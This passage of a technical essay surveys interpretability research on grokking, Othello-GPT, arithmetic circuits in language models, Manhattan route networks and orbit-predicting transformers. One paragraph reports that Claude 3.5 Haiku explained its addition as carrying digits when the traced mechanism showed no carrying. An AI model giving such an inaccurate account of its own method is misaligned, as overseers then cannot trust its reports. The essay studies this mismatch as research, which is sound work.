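where α sets the strength of the decay. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same lead with smaller weights. If the general circuit is the more efficient one but takes longer to form, the network memorises first. Afterwards, training can still lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this logic in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables could grow equally fast, it fell at once, with no delay.

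The explanation also implies that the amount of training data determines which circuit the network ends up using. Memorising requires more weight for each extra training pair, while a general rule covers extra pairs with no additional weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes 2 units of squared weight per pair and the rule takes 3,000 units however many pairs there are. With 1,000 pairs, memorising takes less weight than the rule (2,000 units). With 3,830 pairs, about the number in Nanda and colleagues' training set, memorising takes 7,660 units, more than the rule. The two take the same weight at 1,500 pairs, which is the critical dataset size in this example.

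Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113:

- Memorising should get less efficient as the training set grows, and the general rule should not. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can fit. The weights needed for a given lead grew with the dataset in those networks and stayed level in networks that used the general rule.
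- A network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it trains further on too few pairs. It did, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero. They call this ungrokking.
- The point at which this happens should not depend on the strength of weight decay, which changes how much the weights count but not which circuit needs smaller ones. The results for different strengths almost coincided.
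- Near the critical size, some networks might end up with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs did, one of them at 83%.

The fourth result is the weakest evidence, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them, and the researchers guessed that many of these runs would have generalised fully with more training. Ungrokking is much better evidence, since few people would have expected a network to lose a perfect solution just because some of its training examples were removed.

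The main gap in the account is the role of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some similar pressure towards simpler solutions, but Power and colleagues' network grokked in a million-step run with neither. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training has a weaker built-in preference for such solutions, but accept that their explanation is incomplete. They also do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to form.

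### Inside the network during the delay

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies their finished network used, so they could look for those frequencies in copies saved during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy does not. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, and it is low if the general circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those frequencies, and it is low if memorised answers are enough.

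| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs the training and test curves hardly moved, while the network relied less and less on memorised answers, even for the pairs it had memorised. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. The network therefore learned the rule gradually, even though its test accuracy rose suddenly. The measures that reveal this gradual learning can be calculated only afterwards, because they require the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would grok.

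Later work makes the division into two separate circuits less clear. The 2026 study of majority voting by He, Wang and colleagues also followed a network through grokking, on addition modulo 23. Frequencies were already competing inside each neuron during memorisation, and the memorised solution looked like a noisy version of the final one. Weight decay then pruned the weaker frequencies in two stages. During the first, the weights as a whole were still growing, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network they shrank throughout circuit formation.

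Networks can also keep changing after test accuracy is high. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the learned number vectors, which is roughly how many independent directions they use. Two networks with slightly different caps on weight size had ranks of about 46 and 48 at the moment of grokking. With further training, the first, which had generalised only partly, stayed near 42, while the second dropped to about 12 at least 10,000 steps after the rise in accuracy. Someone comparing the networks only at the moment of grokking would have concluded that they represented numbers in equally complicated ways. Truong also cites work by Prakash and Martin in which much longer training made test accuracy fall back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

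### Changing or removing the delay

If the delay is mostly the time that weight decay takes to shrink a memorised solution, one can estimate it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the relation

delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(W_mem / W_gen)

where W_mem and W_gen are the sums of squared weights in the memorising and generalising solutions and γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. In the simplest training method, γ is the learning rate times the strength of the decay. The logarithm appears because the weights shrink by a fixed proportion at each step, so getting down from four times the final value takes only twice as long as getting down from two times.

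Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to generalise when their weights reach almost the same overall size, which led some researchers to think of that size as a threshold. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks can grok with weights above or below that size. According to the paper, weight size controls how long grokking takes, and the apparent threshold is the size the weights have shrunk to by the time the network groks.

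A delay also requires the network to memorise faster than it generalises, which depends on the network's size and the prime. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of network sizes that reliably grokked narrowed as the prime grew. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten runs. If researchers had started with 197 instead of 113, they might have seen a much less striking phenomenon.

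Researchers can also create or remove the delay by controlling the size of the weights at the start of training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) used this method to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and to remove it on algorithmic tasks.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising by changing the design of the network. One change rescaled every vector passing through the transformer to length 1, so the network could store information only in a vector's direction, and limited the output scores. On addition modulo 113, the average time to generalise fell from about 54,000 epochs to about 2,500, even without weight decay, and training and test accuracy rose together. A separate change, making attention weight every position equally, also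 removed the delay. The networks still used Fourier features, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved over 99% of test accuracy.

The length-1 rule is an inductive bias towards solutions that lie on circles, as the one for modular addition does. When Yildirim tried it on reorderings of five objects, no network generalised within 100,000 epochs, while ordinary transformers succeeded in eight runs out of ten. Yildirim could choose the rule because earlier researchers had already worked out the solution for modular addition.

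The main lesson for the question of concepts is that the delay is not essential, because a network can reach the same kind of solution with a long plateau or with none, depending on the data, the weights and the architecture.

### Diffusion models and language models

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, can also grok. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, assigned the handwritten letters A to W to the numbers 0 to 22 and trained a diffusion model to draw the letter for the sum of two others. When each number always had the same picture, the model first memorised its training pairs and generalised only much later. It represented the numbers internally as waves of four frequencies. The products that the angle identities require, such as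 cos(wa)·sin(wb), appeared before the neurons' non-linear step, so the multiplication seems to have happened in attention, as in Nanda and colleagues' account of the clock.

With 256 different pictures for each number, the model computed the sum early in the noise-removal process and drew the picture in the later steps. Kim and colleagues checked this by inserting a noisy picture of a wrong answer at different stages. The model could correct the answer only up to a certain stage, and they could predict that stage fairly well from how strongly the model's activations concentrated on a few frequencies.

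It is much harder to say whether grokking happens in large language models. In pretraining, the main stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. They usually see each text about once, and no held-out set clearly matches the training set, so even the training and test curves need new definitions.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low, and they measured generalisation by scores on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. They conclude that a single transition for the whole model "cannot be found". But they did find what they call local grokking when they matched groups of training texts with the most similar test questions. Scores on those questions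 rose well after the loss on the matching texts had settled, at different times for different groups.

Their curves differ from the original grokking curves in important ways. A model that sees each text once can have a low loss on a text it has not yet reached, and they acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) adds that Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone.

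Muckatira and colleagues studied grammar instead. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether each gave grammatical phrases such as "this sketch" a higher probability than ungrammatical ones such as "this sketches". They then separated the test items whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. In their main model, for five kinds of grammatical contrast, accuracy on the familiar phrases reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps earlier than accuracy on the others in nearly every run. Random divisions of the items into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag.

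This is a cleaner test, but the effect is weaker. Only six of the 67 candidate contrasts qualified, mostly because the others were too easy, too hard or unsuited to the method, and five of those six showed a lag. Any learner that benefits from having seen a phrase before would also show a lag, because it would do better on familiar phrases first. The gap was also only a few hundred steps, much less dramatic than a network scoring perfectly on one set while guessing on the other. The evidence so far supports delays for particular skills during pretraining, not a moment when a whole language model goes from memorising to understanding. Neither study identified the rule that replaced the memorised answers, and identifying that rule is what makes the case of modular addition convincing.

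### From unseen pairs to the intended abstraction

The tempting argument about grokked networks goes like this:

1. A network that has only memorised its training pairs cannot answer pairs it has never seen.
2. A grokked network answers them correctly.
3. So a grokked network has found the intended abstraction.

A network that has only memorised its training pairs can still answer some held-out pairs correctly. The network in He, Wang and colleagues' study adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish 4 + 5 from 5 + 4. By the end of memorisation, it correctly answered every held-out pair whose reverse was in the training set and failed on the rest. With three quarters of all pairs in training, these reversed pairs alone would give a test accuracy of about 70%. Kim and colleagues avoided this by always putting both orders of a pair in the same set, either training or test.

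With that correction, both premises are sound. Nanda and colleagues' network got nearly all of some 8,900 unseen pairs right, while guessing would be right about once in 113 attempts. The network must therefore be computing its answers by a rule that covers more than its training data. But this does not show that the rule is the intended abstraction.

Networks that use the clock method and networks that use the pizza method both reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy cannot show which method a network uses. Learning curves can also have the shape expected of grokking when the expected mechanism is missing. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on two-step questions that combine two facts. Working out when Barack's wife was born, for instance, requires combining "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964".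 They left 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step training questions. A network that grokked in the usual way answered two-step questions about those facts, and the researchers could read the linking name ("Michelle") from its middle layers.

They then trained another network with extra questions in which the 2,000 facts appeared only as the second step. Its curves also showed grokking, but it did not reach its answers through a linking name that the researchers could read. It may have used a name in a form their method missed. However, the two networks also behaved differently when the researchers fine-tuned them on new facts. The second network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The first could combine them when the new fact came first in the chain, but not when it came second, so even the expected mechanism worked only partly on new facts. These transformers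 reuse the same weights in every layer, and standard ones may behave differently.

Even if only the function a network learns matters, and not its method, the data for modular addition do not determine what that function is in human terms. Power and colleagues point out that their networks receive each number as a bare symbol, and that addition modulo p − 1 then looks exactly like multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p. For example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Renaming each number as its exponent turns the multiplication table into the table for addition modulo 6. We therefore have no reason to say that a network that fills in this table perfectly has learned one operation rather than the other. Yildirim's networks also used a few frequencies to solve multiplication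 modulo 113.

Nanda and colleagues' network differs most clearly from a person when the modulus changes. Someone who understands clock arithmetic but has practised only with 113 can still work out that 50 + 60 is 13 modulo 97. The network will answer 110, because it has no input for the modulus and the numbers on its circles are spaced for 113. The researchers' description of the clock algorithm covers any modulus because it leaves p as a variable, but the network implements the algorithm only for 113.

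The example shows that a network can be perfectly accurate on unseen pairs while having learned a much more limited rule than the human concept. It would be unfair to call this a failure to learn, because nothing in the training data suggests that other moduli exist. A person who had seen only a table of 113 unfamiliar symbols might also complete it without being able to say anything about modulus 97.

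A test for the wider concept has to give the network a way to express it. *Learning to grok* (2024) does this in part. Its transformers see worked examples of a calculation ax + by and have to infer a and b, but the modulus is normally fixed at 29. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) also varies the modulus. In the harder of its two set-ups, a transformer trains on number sequences with many moduli and is then tested on sequences with a modulus it has not seen, so it has to infer the modulus from the numbers. Success would be evidence of a rule with the modulus as a variable, which results on held-out pairs at a single modulus cannot provide.

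Grokking marks a change from stored answers to a general rule, but it does not show whether that rule is the one humans use. The orbit model from the first section raises the same question. It predicted orbits in solar systems outside its training data, so it was not just repeating stored trajectories, but its accuracy does not show whether it computes a force, continues an ellipse or relies on a collection of narrower rules.

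## Telling an abstraction from a collection of heuristics

In 2025 Quanta Magazine concluded that the evidence on generative models favours "bags of heuristics", or many disconnected rules of thumb, over world models. The studies behind that conclusion are less one-sided, and they disagree partly because researchers lack a shared standard for telling the two apart.

### A working criterion

A network holds an abstraction if it computes one quantity that many of its outputs reuse. It holds a collection of heuristics if it covers the same inputs with many local rules, each useful for only some of them. For example, Ines gives directions from a mental map. She works out where she is, then uses that location to choose the next turn, estimate the time left or find the nearest pharmacy. Someone without a mental map could answer the same questions with separate rules, such as "turn left after the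 bridge" and "the pharmacy is two minutes from the bakery".

A heuristic can be far from the intended concept and still work on familiar data. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that was trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. In its training data, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions.

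The criterion also predicts the results of causal interventions. Changing a quantity that many outputs depend on should change all of them consistently, whereas deleting a local rule should cause errors only in the cases it covers.

Ordinary addition shows that the difference between an abstraction and a collection of heuristics is still one of degree. A table with 10,000 entries could add any two numbers from 0 to 99 without computing anything. The school method also uses a table, the 100 sums of two single digits that children memorize. Nobody calls that method a bag of heuristics, because it uses the same 100 sums for every column of digits. Extending the range to 999 would increase the full table to a million entries, but the digit table would stay the same.

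Many mixtures lie between these extremes, and on a finite set of inputs, enough local rules can reproduce the general function exactly. No test of the answers on those inputs could then distinguish the rules from the function. They differ in how widely each rule applies and how fast the number of rules has to grow with the domain.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* expresses doubt that networks contain abstractions distinct from collections of heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that is learned from the training data and whose output later layers can use. It proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in the training data. On this view, an abstraction would be a set of heuristics that fit together unusually well.

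### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board's state, but working it out takes a fairly long calculation.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal Othello play. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a second version without any games that began with it. That version still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have memorised.

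They then tried to read the board from the network's activations. A small non-linear probe could tell whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. The earlier linear probes had failed because they tested for a slightly different human concept from the one the network had learned.

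Both teams also edited the activations so that one disc changed colour, then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the network's list contained about 2.7 errors per position (illegal moves included plus legal moves left out). Nanda and colleagues cut this to 0.10 by adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer. Li and colleagues got 0.12 with a more complicated edit, and 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. A network that had only linked familiar positions to familiar replies would have had no replies linked to those boards.

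By the criterion, this is good evidence for an abstraction, because one internal board affects the predictions for many squares as the rules of Othello require. The finding also extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples.

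None of this explains how the network works out the board or gets from the board to the legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the same network, found mostly narrow rules at both stages. One rule for working out the board is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it.

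The second stage, choosing legal moves, depends on patterns in which a line of the opponent's discs runs from an empty square to one of the player's own discs, making the empty square a legal move. The board has 1,036 such patterns. The report identified 610 neurons that each fire almost exactly when one of a few of these patterns is present. Such neurons in three of the eight layers covered 75% of the patterns, or 91% by a looser standard. Switching one off in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves, as expected if each neuron contributes only a little to the prediction. Other neurons responded to the number of moves played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

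Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a network can often find the legal moves without knowing every disc. But editing the network's internal board still changed its late moves correctly, with 0.11 errors per position, so the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

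Readers' comments under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* offer the best reply to the heuristic reading. Replaying a game move by move can take 60 steps in sequence, and the network has only eight layers, so it must do many checks at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if all its checks ran at the same time. One reader proposed asking whether a short description generates the whole set of rules. If so, the set amounts to an algorithm run in parallel.

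The legal-move patterns pass this test easily. The one-sentence rule about lines of discs generates all 1,036 of them, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. The rules for working out who owns each disc are a harder case, since at least some of them are guesses that other rules have to override. The report could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

So the two readings of Othello-GPT are compatible. The network uses local rules to compute the board and read from it, and many outputs reuse that board. Another game-playing network, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, does more than match patterns on the current board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it represents the best future moves internally, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on these representations.

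### Arithmetic in language models

Othello-GPT learned one game from data made for that purpose. Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, so it is less obvious that they should learn a general method for addition.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and measured how much each neuron affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to get most answers right. They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to see what it responded to. One neuron fired for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range.

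Such rules can combine to single out an answer, as neurons do in modular addition. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 130 to 165, and a third boosts answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three.

The researchers sorted neurons into types by the rule they seemed to follow, such as "the first number is even", and could classify 91% of the most important ones. They then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall further because several types of rule support each answer. Copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training showed the same mechanism from the earliest point where the model could do arithmetic well, with no sign that it had replaced an earlier one.

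Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They proposed that the models represent a number a by its size and its positions on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They call this shape a generalised helix because, with one circle and one straight direction, the numbers would wind around like a spiral staircase. Adding angles on these circles is the clock algorithm again, with the circles chosen to suit base ten. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit. On it, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles for the same two numbers add up to 342°, the position of 95.

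To test whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers, researchers gave it one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.2 at the best layer. Inserting the model's real activations for that number raised it by 8.3, while a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. The position where GPT-J produces its answer also contained a helix for the sum, a + b. At some layers, the nine numbers describing that helix restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary of the activations that used 27 numbers.

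The two accounts overlap heavily. Nikankin and colleagues classify a neuron that fires when the first number is even as a heuristic, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account the same neuron reads the circle with T = 2. The criterion for an abstraction is whether the model computes the helix for the sum once and reuses it. In GPT-J, the later layers do seem to read the answer from that helix.

It remains unknown how the middle layers turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use the angle identities from school trigonometry but could not isolate that calculation, and a collection of local rules could also produce the result. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5. The evidence for heuristics has limits too. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they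 chose the rule types themselves by looking for patterns people would recognise. A neuron can match a human description such as "answers from 150 to 180" while contributing to a less familiar calculation.

A third study shows why the number of inputs a rule covers is not enough to classify it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute, traced how its features influenced the answer, and tested their conclusions by changing those features in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95.

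When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The trace for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while learning its method of adding separately during training. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about whether it uses an abstraction.

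The feature for 6 and 9 was active in very different texts, although its rule looks like a heuristic because it covers just two of the 100 ordered pairs of last digits. In a list of astronomical measurements, the feature helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model produce the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's output changed to 1998.

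The rule covers only particular digits, but the model uses it in many contexts, much like an entry in a child's addition table. The rough estimate of size is less like the school method, which finds the tens digit exactly by carrying. This evidence comes from one detailed trace, and the team reports that the technique gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The language models in these three studies are all old by now, with GPT-J dating from 2021 and none newer than 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes may add differently, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time must do so. The results show what kinds of mechanism a model can learn from predicting text, but they don't establish how current models add.

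### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The arithmetic studies looked for local rules by examining the network's internals. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues looked for them in the behavior of transformers they had trained to give directions in Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way connections. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. All used the architecture of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

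They did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top-ranked turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points. Linear probes also identified the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers then compared pairs of different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The valid continuations depend only on the current intersection and the destination, so a network that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after both routes. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and letting it continue.

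| Training routes | Intersection readable by a probe | Same continuations accepted | Valid trips, no detours | Detour chance 1% per turn | 10% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

When each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, 31% of trips failed. Training examples for shortest routes averaged about 41 symbols, so only about a third of trips should have contained any detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of those trips fail.

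Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes generated by each network. Their method kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route required them. For the network trained on random routes, the map contained streets that ran in directions contradicting their labels and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone do not explain the errors in the network's map.

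However, that network also coped well with detours, even when half of its turns were replaced. An incoherent map is evidence against a perfect model of the streets, but the network could still have a good partial one. The test that compares continuations is also strict, since one disagreement among 30 samples counts as a failure. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the same network scored 100%.

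Another objection applies to the networks trained on shortest routes. The comparison used random routes to each intersection, a kind these networks had never seen. Their low scores show that what they learned does not cover such routes, but not how they track position on efficient ones. A companion test checks whether a network distinguishes different places. It requires the network to accept every legal turn, but these networks learned to propose only efficient ones, so they would do badly on part of the test even if they knew the map perfectly. Their failure to handle detours is harder to dismiss, because anyone with a usable map can recover from a wrong turn.

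### Inside and outside the familiar range

Othello shows the same contrast. Besides the Othello-GPT trained on random games, there is a version trained on games from human championships. Without interference, both complete legal games practically every time. Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal moves, and the championship version then finished only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. The championship version also failed almost every time to accept the same continuations after two openings that led to the same board, while the other passed 98% of the time. (A later study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues applied their fine-tuning test to Othello as well.)

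The networks trained on random play and random routes learned more of the underlying structure, possibly because their data included situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid. The random datasets were also much larger, which could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. The Manhattan network trained on routes with simulated traffic had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet it handled detours slightly worse.

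In these cases the weakness appeared only when the inputs differed from the training data. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives an older example from Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A network that played skilfully did much worse after researchers shifted the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change a human player would barely notice.

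The arithmetic studies did not put their models in that position. They used numbers small enough for the model to read as a single symbol, at most 1,000 in Llama3-8B, and found the local rules by examining the models' internals. In a more extreme case, the neurons of the Othello-GPT trained on random games follow narrow rules, but those rules cover the board so thoroughly that even frequent detours rarely expose a mistake. Whether we call this mechanism an abstraction or a very complete set of heuristics then matters little for predicting its legal moves. The choice matters more for planetary orbits, where no finite set of local rules can cover every case.

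## Predicting planetary orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law gives the gravitational force at every point of every orbit in one short formula, so a network that had learned it should need only a few examples to answer new questions about gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of their orbit network on small new tasks, such as predicting the force on a planet. The original network forecast orbits almost perfectly, but the copy fine-tuned to predict forces got them badly wrong.

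### Ten million solar systems

Each training sequence came from a different simulated solar system, with one star and up to ten planets. The star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and the orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Each sequence listed 1,000 positions, giving the bodies' positions in turn at regular intervals. The interval was a week in half the sequences and six months in the rest, and a marker at the start of each sequence indicated which. The network never received masses, velocities or forces.

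The researchers treated forecasting like predicting the next word of a text. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the bins for the next position. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well. The ten million sequences contained 20 billion tokens, the symbols a transformer reads, and training went through them 25 times.

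On solar systems outside its training data, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). Compared with a baseline that keeps the planet's position fixed, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues based their test, the inductive bias probe, on the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function could have produced the data, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other on average. A learner can only be good at some functions, and its inductive bias determines which. A world model also defines a set of functions, those that depend only on the state, and the probe checks whether a network tends to learn functions from that set.

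The simplest version applies to domains with a finite number of states and to questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1:

1. Toss a coin for every state to decide whether its answer is 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 inputs and label each with the answer for its state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on those examples.
4. Record the copy's answers to a fixed set of other inputs.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

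Marking the answers right or wrong would make little sense, because many states never appear among the 100 examples and the world model allows either answer for them. The researchers look instead at which inputs receive the same answer. Write m_D(x) for the answer to input x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and let [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] equal 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The two measures are then

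respecting state = average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state = 1 − average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where both averages also run over the datasets.

For example, suppose the domain is addition modulo 7. The sums 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2, while 1 + 2 and 4 + 6 both equal 3. Here are some invented answers from four fine-tuned copies:

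| Copy | 5 + 4 | 6 + 3 | 1 + 2 | 4 + 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers agree in six of the eight comparisons between sums with the same result (two comparisons for each copy), so the score for respecting state is 0.75. They agree in eight of the 16 comparisons between sums with different results, so the score for distinguishing state is 0.5. A perfect learner would also average 0.5 here, because coin tosses give two states the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

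Both measures are necessary because a network that answered 1 to every input would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. A network that answered at random would often give different answers to inputs with different states, but it would also do so for inputs with the same state.

### Comparing the orbit network with an oracle

Two orbits almost never have exactly the same masses, positions and velocities, so the orbit version of the probe measures how close two answers are. For inputs x and x′ it uses

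I(x, x′) = − average over datasets of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

which is zero if the answers always coincide and more negative the further apart they are. (The general definition also allows a simple adjustment to one answer before the comparison, but the orbit experiment makes none.)

To find out which pairs of orbits should get similar answers, the researchers calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They sort pairs of inputs into groups by the oracle's value and average the network's value within each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the two values match in every group, and a plot of one against the other follows a 45-degree line.

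In each of the 100 orbit datasets, the target was a different weighted sum of the six numbers in Newton's state: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The network's results were far from the line. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

This comparison is unfair to the network in one way, because the oracle receives the masses while the network has to infer them from positions. A star's mass affects how fast its planets move, but a light planet's own mass hardly affects its path, since light and heavy planets at the same distance accelerate towards the star almost equally. No learner could therefore infer a light planet's mass from positions. The force tests largely avoid this problem.

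### Asking for the force

In the first force test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets and gave it the true force vector at 1% of the positions. They scaled the forces so that the strongest one in each orbit had length 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct vector always points towards the Sun, and its length depends only on distance. At twice the planet's smallest distance, for instance, its length is 1/4. The network still predicted the forces poorly.

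For each new position, the oracle in this test found the two labelled positions with the most similar true states and used their forces to predict the new force. It did well even though it contained no law of gravity. Knowing the relevant state is therefore enough to get good predictions from this small number of labels, even with crude interpolation.

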